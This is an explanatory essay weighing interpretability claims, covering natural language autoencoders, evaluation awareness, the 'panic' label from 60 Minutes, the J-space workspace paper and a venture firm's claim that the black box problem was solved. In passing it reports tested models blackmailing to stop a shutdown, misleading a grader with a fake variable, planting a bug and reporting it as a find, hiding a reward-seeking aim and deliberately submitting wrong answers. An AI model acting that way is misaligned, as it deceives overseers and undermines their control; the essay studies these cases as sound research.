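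Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the rule "arbitrary" and warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a result of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

The post's comparison still mostly holds, although ordinary conversations are not the closest match for a coding benchmark. The paper also reports results for 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Two of them (4%) were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Comparing 26% with 4% in the post would have been fairer, and the gap is still large.

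The meaning of the flagged descriptions is less clear. One excerpt that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model might recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that anyone is testing it. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97% of them. This is evidence that the judge graded reliably, but not that the descriptions were right about Claude.

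The measure did worst on the blackmail test, which Anthropic chose for its video. Claude's written reasoning in that test mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected the suspicion, so the tool can evidently miss a suspicion that Claude has stated explicitly. The 50 tokens seldom included the passage where Claude mentioned being tested, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to that passage showed no awareness of a test.

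Since the researchers couldn't check the measure against Claude's actual beliefs, they looked at whether it moved in the right direction. They did this in three ways:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test.
- They steered Claude towards or away from awareness of being tested. The measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations where they tried both directions.
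- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

This is good evidence that the measure responds to how much a conversation looks like a test. It is weaker evidence about Claude's beliefs, because the describing model might pick up an exam-like style from the activation and infer on its own that the conversation is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the describing model could "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". They speculate that this is less likely because it receives only one activation instead of the whole conversation.

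They also mention the much simpler method of asking Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer NLAs because Claude might only work out the answer when asked, or might not answer honestly. Both reasons are sensible, but they argue the point without testing it, so there is no baseline from asking Claude to compare with the 26%.

### Descriptions that researchers could check

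The most convincing result concerns a fault with a cause outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user's message mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In all five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language of the reply well before Claude wrote in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

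The researchers guessed that some training examples had a prompt translated into English and a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The guess could easily have been wrong, and they could check it without trusting the NLA. Anthropic writes in its post that this data "caused" the behaviour, while the paper says the data corroborated the hypothesis. The difference is small.

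The evidence from the Mythos Preview audit is weaker. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it. The post says that NLAs "revealed" Claude's thoughts about avoiding detection, whereas the paper says that the explanations "suggest" them. "Suggest" is more accurate, because a person who read only the code would probably suspect the same motive, and the model that wrote the descriptions might have too.

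The researchers also edited some descriptions to see whether Claude's behaviour would change. They ran the original and edited versions through the rebuilding model and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Changing the planned rhyme in a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

In another test, a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt promised a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than with a random change. The blog post calls this the strongest causal evidence in the paper. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API, so the evidence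 is weaker than that description suggests.

Finally, Anthropic tested NLAs in the auditing game on the Claude model with a hidden aim of pleasing reward models. This time the auditors were AI agents. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden aim in 12 to 15% of runs. Agents without an NLA did so in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA improved the success rate at least fourfold on a hard task, but agents using it still failed in at least 85% of runs.

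Two details in the paper make the result look less general. First, the researchers trained this NLA on activations from just before the model's midpoint, because earlier work had found a feature for reward model errors there. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, as in most of the paper's other tests, often mentioned individual quirks but not the aim behind them. An auditor of a real model wouldn't have that earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

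Second, the describing model began as a copy of the flawed model, so it had already been trained on the fake documents about reward models. When given an activation from a recipe with unexpected chocolate, it may have drawn on that training to describe the motivation. The clue would be useful to an auditor either way, but it is hard to be sure that the NLA read the motivation "directly out of the target model's thoughts", in the post's words.

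The agents with an NLA also did better when they could search the full training data. When agents could search only the first part, which contained the fake documents, a search for "reward model" found those documents almost at once and the NLA did not help. The post calls the game a toy and advises caution about the results.

### True themes and invented details

The descriptions often contain confabulations, fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the text. In the couplet example, the NLA attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that contained nothing like it.

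Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, then had a smaller Claude model pick out the checkable claims in its output and compare each one with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about particular names or details. The figures below are the paper's, as reported by researchers who later tested the method on another model.

| Type of claim | Share that the text supports |
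|---|---|
| Theme ("the text concerns Korean historical records") | 64% |
| Entity (a particular king or book) | 28% |
| Detail (such as an alleged quotation) | 24% |

A claim about an entity or a detail is therefore roughly three times as likely to be false as true. Most of the false claims are still related to the subject. For a passage on Korean history, for instance, the NLA's output included the name of a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

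Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to single statements. This is sensible, but their rule for evaluation awareness does nearly the opposite, because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to meet it. Awareness of a test is closer to a theme than to a detail, which makes the inconsistency somewhat less serious.

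All of these rates apply to claims about the text. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for claims about Claude's reasoning, because there is nothing to compare them with. With more training, the FVE rose, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined.

### An NLA that learned from falsehoods

Anthropic released its training code and several NLAs for open models, so outsiders could test the method in a way that had been impossible with Claude 3 Sonnet's features. In the summer of 2026, a group of independent researchers used the code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to find out how much an NLA depends on the summaries it starts from.

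The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way, as a control. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false but still related to the text. Both NLAs then went through the usual reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, since they couldn't check whether it was also true of the model's computation.

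| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods rebuilt the activations almost as well as the control, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims very slightly more truthful and the control's claims less truthful. An accurate reconstruction is therefore not good evidence that a description is true.

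The researchers offer two possible explanations. One is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that rebuilding depends mostly on the paragraph about the last token. An NLA they trained on this paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims vary with the text in some regular way that the rebuilding model learns to decode, in which case the descriptions would work partly as a code.

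Anthropic's researchers had looked for such a code in their own NLAs and found little sign of one. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE dropped only slightly, so the rebuilding model seems to use the meaning of the words rather than a hidden pattern in them. However, this test doesn't show whether the descriptions are true, because a false description also keeps its meaning when translated.

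The Qwen experiment has serious limits of its own. It used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's setup. Even the control got only 7.6% of its claims right, so it was a poor NLA, much worse than the one for Opus 4.6, though the comparison is rough because the two studies scored claims differently. Anthropic also did not start its NLAs from deliberate falsehoods.

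Another part of the experiment favours Anthropic. The researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the describing model learned to repeat it. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every text, so it carried no information about the activation. Training can apparently remove a useless opinion that Claude has added to the summaries, but it does not discourage a falsehood that helps rebuild the activation.

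So the experiment undermines the video's argument that a match is a sign of accuracy. It casts much less doubt on the discovery of the faulty training data, which the researchers confirmed independently.

### The limits that readers heard about

Anthropic acknowledged several of these problems in the post. It called the possibility that explanations are wrong "the most important limitation", showed readers the invented white jacket, and warned that similar errors could affect claims about Claude's reasoning, where they are harder to catch. The company said it tries to corroborate findings by other methods before fully trusting them, and that NLAs are too expensive to use on every token of a long transcript.

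The post leaves out how often the different kinds of claim are false, that the NLA starts from Claude's guesses, and that one description in 50 is enough for a transcript to count as aware. The last omission matters most, because readers will take 26% as the share of problems on which Claude knows that it is being tested. Adding a phrase such as "in at least one of 50 sampled places" would have fixed this.

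The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* handled the numbers better than its headline suggests. It reported that the measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, which shows the overall pattern better than a single high figure does. But the headline continues "Models are now faking their own reasoning traces". Reasoning traces are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The NLA results suggest that Claude left a suspicion out of its reasoning, which is different from faking that reasoning.

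The article also discusses an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, but its main example doesn't fit the headline either. A model listed the correct answers in its reasoning and then deliberately submitted some wrong ones, so its reasoning was accurate even though its submission was deceptive.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* was more technical and accused Anthropic of skipping three structural problems. Besides the inherited voice, it said that the auditing result makes the method look better than it is, because NLAs "only win when training data is withheld". In the paper, though, agents with the full training data also did better with an NLA. The blog post also said that Anthropic played down the cost, although Anthropic's own post has a paragraph on it.

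The third problem could arise in future if a developer rewarded a model whenever an NLA described its activations as harmless. The model could learn to produce activations that get harmless descriptions while still behaving badly. Amodei had warned against making the same mistake with his proposed brain scan. The May results don't have this problem because Anthropic left the target model unchanged when it trained the NLA.

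## Reports of panic, introspection and a global workspace in Claude

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences, but researchers and journalists often summarize an activation in a single word. Since late 2025, some of those words have been names for emotions or kinds of awareness. If a pattern in Claude's activations is labeled "panic", many people will conclude that Claude panicked, even though they would take the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to mean only that the pattern represents the bridge.

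### "Panic" on 60 Minutes

In November 2025, the American television programme 60 Minutes ran a segment on Anthropic. The written version, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, describes the same kind of blackmail test that Anthropic later featured in its video on natural language autoencoders. In the test, Claude was running an email account at an invented company and threatened to expose an affair by an employee called Kyle unless he cancelled its shutdown within five minutes.

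Joshua Batson, who had also spoken to the press about attribution graphs, described what his team had seen inside the model. In CBS News's paraphrase, the team "noticed patterns of activity they identified as panic" when Claude recognised that it was about to be shut down. Batson may have put it more carefully. CBS News doesn't report how the team chose the label, whether the patterns were also active in calmer conversations, or whether Claude still made the threat when someone suppressed them.

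The same passage states that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings". CBS News presumably wanted to stop readers from taking "panic" literally, but the evidence doesn't support this statement either, because a pattern of activity can't show whether Claude feels panic or anything else.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a version of the same test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a new tool that lists the words most closely tied to an activation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, the list included "leverage" and "scandal". When it read about the shutdown, the list included "threat", "survival" and "preservation", and later "death". The examples they give for this test don't include "panic".

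The word "panic" does appear in a different test, where Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. Claude decided to plant a bug and report it as a discovery, and "panic" was on the list at the comma where it switched to this plan. The paper's introduction uses the word as its example of an emotional reaction. But programmers call one kind of system crash a "kernel panic", so the word may come from the subject matter. The paper's short account of the case doesn't discuss this possibility.

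### From a representation of panic to panic

"Claude panicked" could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A pattern associated with panic was active | The pattern responds to panic in many texts and is inactive in similar texts without it |
| Claude represented *itself* as panicking | The pattern differs from the one for Kyle's panic, or a fictional character's |
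| The pattern contributed to the threat | Threats become rarer when researchers suppress this pattern, but not when they suppress others |
| Claude was in a state that works like panic | The pattern also leads to haste and poor judgement in unrelated tasks |
| Claude felt panic | An accepted theory of which systems have feelings, and evidence that Claude meets its conditions |

The CBS article supports the first claim at most. Even the second is difficult to establish because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, an earlier study by Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character or the AI assistant. Kyle also had good reason to panic, so the directions may have been encoding his panic.

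Gurnee and colleagues ran the kind of experiment needed to test the third claim, but on suspicion instead of panic. They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This suggests that recognizing the test helped keep Claude from blackmail. It wasn't the only reason, because Claude still declined in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Viewers would have learned much more from a similar experiment on the "panic" patterns than from the word alone.

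### The theory and the J-space

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s to explain how the brain makes some information conscious. The brain has many specialised processors, for vision, movement and so on, that mostly work in parallel and without awareness. When information enters a shared workspace, all the other processors can read it, and the person can talk about it or reason with it. The workspace holds very little, so information competes to enter it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which entry is sudden and all-or-nothing, which they call ignition.

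Global workspace theory describes *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Philosophers distinguish this from *phenomenal consciousness*, in which there is something it is like to be in a state. They disagree about whether either can occur without the other.

To look for a workspace in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues began with speech. They wanted to find representations that the model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a tiny change to an activation would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. In a single prompt, this effect depends on the context. If a question asks for a capital city, pushing the activation towards "France" makes "Paris" more likely. The researchers therefore averaged over 1,000 prompts, which should mostly leave the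 general tendency to say "France". In slightly simplified notation:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activation at the same or a later token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. "Norm" rescales the result, and $W_U$ is the model's own map from a final activation to a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list consists of the highest-scoring tokens.

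This gives each token a direction at each layer. The J-space consists of all activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations.

The J-lens produces lists of words rather than sentences, so it can't invent a white jacket as the natural language autoencoder did. But the lack of sentences also makes its output hard to interpret. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, the list doesn't show how the model connects them. Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't make sense of some lists at all.

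### What they tested, and on which models

Most of the experiments used Sonnet 4.5. The researchers repeated the key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and did some analyses on Opus 4.6.

The researchers first tested how the model uses the J-space. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens listed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

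Another swap affected some tasks but not others, as the theory predicts. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude evidently used the label to answer questions about the language but didn't need it to write in it.

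They also looked for three structural properties of a workspace:

- **A limited range of layers.** The lists became meaningful about a third of the way through the model. Shortly before the end, they turned into predictions of the next word.
- **Limited capacity.** About 25 directions were active at once, but many of them were variations on one theme. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point.
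- **Broadcasting.** The model's MLP layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a small group of attention heads specialised in copying them from one token to another.

The researchers also found some evidence of ignition. When they fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions, the early layers reflected the proportions, while the later ones settled on one country. They did not find separate specialised processors, or the loops through which a brain sustains its workspace. They therefore write that the J-space shares "only some" of the workspace's architecture, but the paper's title leaves out this qualification.

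In its post for general readers, Anthropic says that when researchers blocked Claude's J-space, Claude "still interacted normally" but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Both claims are too strong. The researchers removed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words Claude was about to say. Claude's score on the knowledge test MMLU hardly changed, but its scores on questions with a hidden step fell, to near zero in the most severe version. Translation and summarising also became much worse, so a user would be unlikely to say that Claude interacted normally. But Claude coped much better with maths problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The heading in the paper, which refers to "impairing internal reasoning", is more accurate.

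### Asking Claude what is on its mind

If the J-space holds what Claude can report, Claude should be able to report something that researchers put there. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran experiments of this kind, inserting concepts into a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. In the 2026 variant, the researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it detected. They also wrote the start of Claude's reply, which claimed that it had found one.

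When the researchers hadn't inserted a concept, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant". That word had also been on the J-lens list while Claude was reading the question, so the researchers guessed that Claude was drawing on whatever was in its J-space at that point. To test this, they inserted other concepts there. When they inserted "lightning", Claude said that it had detected lightning, and it didn't mention lightning anywhere else in its reply. Claude named the inserted concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the researchers disabled the attention heads that copy J-space content. Disabling other heads didn't lower the rate.

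This is good evidence that such a report can depend on an internal state. It doesn't show that Claude notices when someone has tampered with that state, because the reply apparently began with a claim of detection in these trials too. To test that, researchers would have to let Claude answer freely, both with and without an insertion, and count false alarms as well as successes. Otherwise, a model that always claimed to have found a thought would get a perfect score.

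A model that can report one of its states isn't necessarily reliable about others. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic research on addition, in which a model's explanation of how it reached an answer bore little resemblance to the method it had used.

The paper's most striking sign of self-awareness is the word "damn", which appeared when the researchers told Claude to copy out a sentence without thinking about a certain concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept almost always showed up in the J-space anyway. "Damn" also showed up there in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" did in 93%. In the base model, the version of Claude before its training as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. Neither kind of word appeared when the researchers told either model to think about the concept.

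The paper's introduction says that "damn" appears when the model "fails to suppress a thought", but the later section only tentatively calls the result "a trace of metacognition" and says that the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Claude failed in nearly every trial, so the researchers had hardly any successes for comparison. To find out whether "damn" appears only when Claude fails, they would need an easier task at which it sometimes succeeds.

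The researchers also asked Claude to describe its own stream of consciousness. When they removed the most active J-space directions, Claude wrote just as fluently but more mechanically, with far fewer words for sensations and feelings. The same thing happened when Claude described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to help Claude write about experience in general, so the change in its self-descriptions is weak evidence that Claude has experiences or that the removal switched them off.

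### Whether a workspace would make Claude conscious

Gurnee and colleagues "take no position" on how access consciousness relates to subjective experience. They write that the features they found may or may not be necessary or sufficient for it.

Anthropic invited three responses and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache read drafts and proposed further experiments, and the researchers added several tests in response. Outsiders therefore had more influence on this paper before its release than on the one about Claude 3 Sonnet's features. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and two of them had developed the theory it was applying.

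Dehaene and Naccache are the most enthusiastic. They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" in a commentary whose first draft, Dehaene acknowledges, was written with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They think that becoming conscious of something consists in its entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so a machine with a workspace would have what matters for consciousness. They still see large differences between Claude and people. Claude has no body that could produce pain or pleasure, and it doesn't form lasting memories from a conversation. They also doubt that it has a continuous sense of self.

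The second response comes from Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They consider the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced. But they aren't convinced that the J-space is a single structure. Claude may instead have many representations that it can report and reason with, each with its own mechanism. They add that the J-lens selects directions for their influence on what the model says, so their unusually wide effects aren't surprising. This objection weakens the evidence of broadcasting, but it has less force against the Spanish passage, where the surprising result was that the swap left one task unaffected.

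Butlin and colleagues remain "highly uncertain" about whether models like Claude have subjective experiences, and recommend only a modest increase in the probability that they do. They suggest that having a word in the J-space might resemble thinking about the concept. A person can think that something is bad without feeling bad, so "panic" on a list of words wouldn't amount to an unpleasant experience even if Claude were conscious. They add that consciousness may require living cells, in which case no test of a model's computations could show that it is conscious.

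Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote the third response and repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is persuaded that models have what he calls a "cognitive space" or "working memory". He reasons that a model answering a question with several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and that storing each concept in a consistent form lets many later computations use it. He is less sure about some of the structural findings. He has no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace, which he finds the least interesting claim, and the paper did little to change his mind about consciousness.

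Forrest and Caravello discuss the paper in *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss. The question mark softens the title, but a precondition is something consciousness cannot exist without, and the researchers expressly leave open whether that is true here. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, asks whether the work demonstrates that Claude has subjective experiences. It answers "no" and adds that the work "does not demonstrate the opposite either". This answer is correct and as short as CBS's "no thoughts or feelings".

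### When a mental word is useful

The best argument for mental vocabulary is that it lets people predict behaviour from a short description. "Claude suspects a test" is much easier to understand than a list of 28 directions, and readers can correctly infer from it what might happen when someone removes those directions.

The idea of a workspace also led to a new training method. If Claude reasons with things that it could say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruptions. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to answer questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" mid-task. They then gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug, and asked for a progress report without the question about honesty. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 directions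 for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the model without this training.

This was a risky prediction, and it succeeded. But the term "working memory" would probably have suggested the same experiment without invoking consciousness. Nanda agrees that the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions, though he warns against reading too much into such results after the fact.

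The argument against mental words is that readers infer more from them than the researchers tested. A reader who hears that Claude panicked may assume that it was distressed, deserves sympathy or is dangerous to rely on, although the experiment tested none of this. Avoiding all such words isn't practical, since even Nanda's cautious account uses "memory" and "cognitive". It makes more sense to ask what else should be true if a particular word is accurate. If "panic" is the right word for those patterns, they should also make Claude hasty and careless in tasks unrelated to a shutdown, which researchers could test by steering. The claim that Claude *feels* panic adds no prediction that anyone knows how to check.

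CBS News could have written that patterns linked to panic became active when Claude read about the shutdown, and that nobody knows whether Claude feels anything.

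## The claim to lawmakers that the black box problem was "resolved"

In late 2023, the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told President Biden, the US Senate and the British House of Lords that the AI industry had solved the black box problem. It used this as an argument against regulating open-source AI. The firm named no paper to support the claim, which was much bigger than the exaggerations in the earlier cases. Those grew out of real experiments, and most could be traced to a paper.

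### One sentence for three audiences

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order with a plan for the government to develop guidelines for testing AI models. Andreessen Horowitz sent him an open letter of protest within days. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued that making AI companies report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, as the Press Herald reported. He also thought the order could affect the open-source community.

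The signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, also signed, as did the heads of Shopify, Replit and Mistral. Mistral had a direct interest because it releases open models.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the claim. The signatories acknowledged that AI safety advocates often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

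The firm later used the same sentence in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. It seems to have adapted the evidence from an American text. A partial copy of Andreessen Horowitz's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* calls "America's AI leadership" crucial and, in the next sentence, refers to the UK's place as a technological beacon.

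Casado submitted a written statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, to the Senate's 6 December 2023 forum on AI risk. The statement made the claim slightly stronger: "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023).

He didn't say which advances he meant, and his statement cites no research on this or anything else, although he complains that people who fear AI offer "minimal or no data" and asks for "factual, data-driven analysis". Yudkowsky and Soares also call the advances in the letter "unspecified". The Stanford policy brief recommends checking such claims against the evidence, but this one came with no evidence to check.

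Early readers seem to have passed over the black box claim. McNamara (2023), who counted himself among the signatories, summarised the letter on his blog on 3 November in *Open Source AI*. He covered innovation, security, transparency and the military, but not this claim. The Press Herald didn't mention it either.

### Why the argument needed the claim

Casado had several arguments for open source that don't depend on interpretability. He argued that open models let small companies compete with large ones and let academics study systems they couldn't afford to build. He also argued that heavy regulation would help China overtake the United States.

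The black box sentence is part of his argument about security. He compares open source to peer review, saying that when anyone can read a program's code, "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" search it for flaws and the community quickly fixes what they find. He concludes that this scrutiny "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary".

This argument is reasonable for ordinary software, because programmers write code that other programmers can read. An open AI model consists mostly of numbers that nobody wrote, and millions of people can look at them without being able to tell whether they contain a flaw. Casado's comparison works only if the black box problem has been solved and people can read those numbers.

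Even if the problem had been solved, his conclusion wouldn't have followed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that being able to read what goes on inside an AI doesn't automatically let anyone change it as they like. Anyone can also download an open model and train it further, so finding no problems in the original is weak evidence about the altered copies.

The firm could have truthfully made the weaker claim that open models let outsiders examine and experiment on them. Independent researchers later used this access to test natural language autoencoders on Qwen. This is a good reason to value open models, and Casado makes much the same point when he writes about academic research. Open models help people work on the black box problem, but that doesn't show that the work is finished.

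### What researchers could explain in late 2023

The best-known recent advance was *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), which Anthropic had published about a month before the letter. They trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

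This result was important because it suggested that researchers could separate the concepts they kept finding mixed together in single neurons. But the model was tiny. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has over 9,000 times as many neurons, with 49,152 in each of its 96 layers. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet didn't appear until the following May.

In an optimistic post for general readers, Anthropic said that, for the first time, it felt the main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. Anthropic had yet to overcome that obstacle, though a hurried reader might think the hard part was over.

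Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes a note by Chris Olah, who led the team, on how his view of the field had changed by July 2024. A year earlier, he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. The note lists new problems under the title "The Next Five Hurdles".

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what "resolved" would mean by comparing language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers had put each number in it for a reason, so they could have explained the full meaning of every number and predicted with some confidence how changing one would change the program's play.

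By December 2024, a year after the letter, one of the most impressive results Yudkowsky and Soares had seen was much more modest. Many language models said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, looked at which neurons were active in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while it answered the question. Some of the most active ones had earlier responded to texts about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer.

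Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he notes that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares put the field's progress at less than a thousandth of what Deep Blue's engineers knew, though they admit they didn't calculate this figure. Both are campaigners who believe advanced AI could kill everyone, so they have a reason to stress how little people understand. However, researchers at the AI companies agreed with them that nobody had solved the black box problem.

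### Rejections and concessions

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all since acknowledged this lack of understanding.

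Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024) drew wider attention to the firm's evidence to the House of Lords. The blog said that no AI researcher would support the claim, despite "some recent promising first steps". It concluded that the firm either didn't understand the basics of a field it invests in or was committing perjury, though it used "perjury" loosely, since nobody had sworn to the written submission.

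The blog also overlooked LeCun, one of the most famous AI researchers, who had signed the letter to Biden containing the same sentence. But people who sign an open letter usually agree with its main demand and may not have checked every line. Carmack, who also signed, said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

Casado also conceded the point when people pressed him, according to *Lies and deception*, an article the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Lovely writes that Casado had "retracted" the claim months earlier but still had the letter pinned to the top of his Twitter page. Casado and the firm didn't respond to a request for comment.

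It is generous to call this a retraction, because a scientist who retracts a paper tells its readers. Casado's most important readers were in the White House, the Senate and the House of Lords. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any of the signatories has contacted the American or British government to correct the record.

### What the governments did with it

The claim can't have influenced Biden's executive order, because he signed it before the firm wrote to him. The firm was trying to influence the policy that followed.

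Casado was one of many participants in the Senate forum. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* also lists Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's risks, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The senators therefore had written statements from people with very different views.

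Senate majority leader Schumer (2023) took up part of the case for open source in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, saying that competition among open-source developers could help improve safety and security controls. But he added a condition about how the leading developers design their models, so he clearly didn't think that openness alone had made the models safe.

The following year, the Senate's roadmap for AI policy still treated opacity as an open question. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes the roadmap as saying that "black boxes" may raise questions about whether companies are obeying existing laws. The drafters probably would not have written this if they had believed Casado.

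The British case is harder to judge. The conclusions of the committee's February 2024 report overlap with what the firm wanted. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee thought the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more to promote opportunities. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

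Andreessen Horowitz had also warned of regulatory capture, but so had many others, including Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab. He told reporters in November 2023 that lobbying by big companies could produce rules that hurt smaller ones. A committee can also worry about regulatory capture whether or not anyone can read a model's activations. Their shared concern is therefore very weak evidence that the black box sentence persuaded the committee of anything.

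### Whether AI laboratories share the blame

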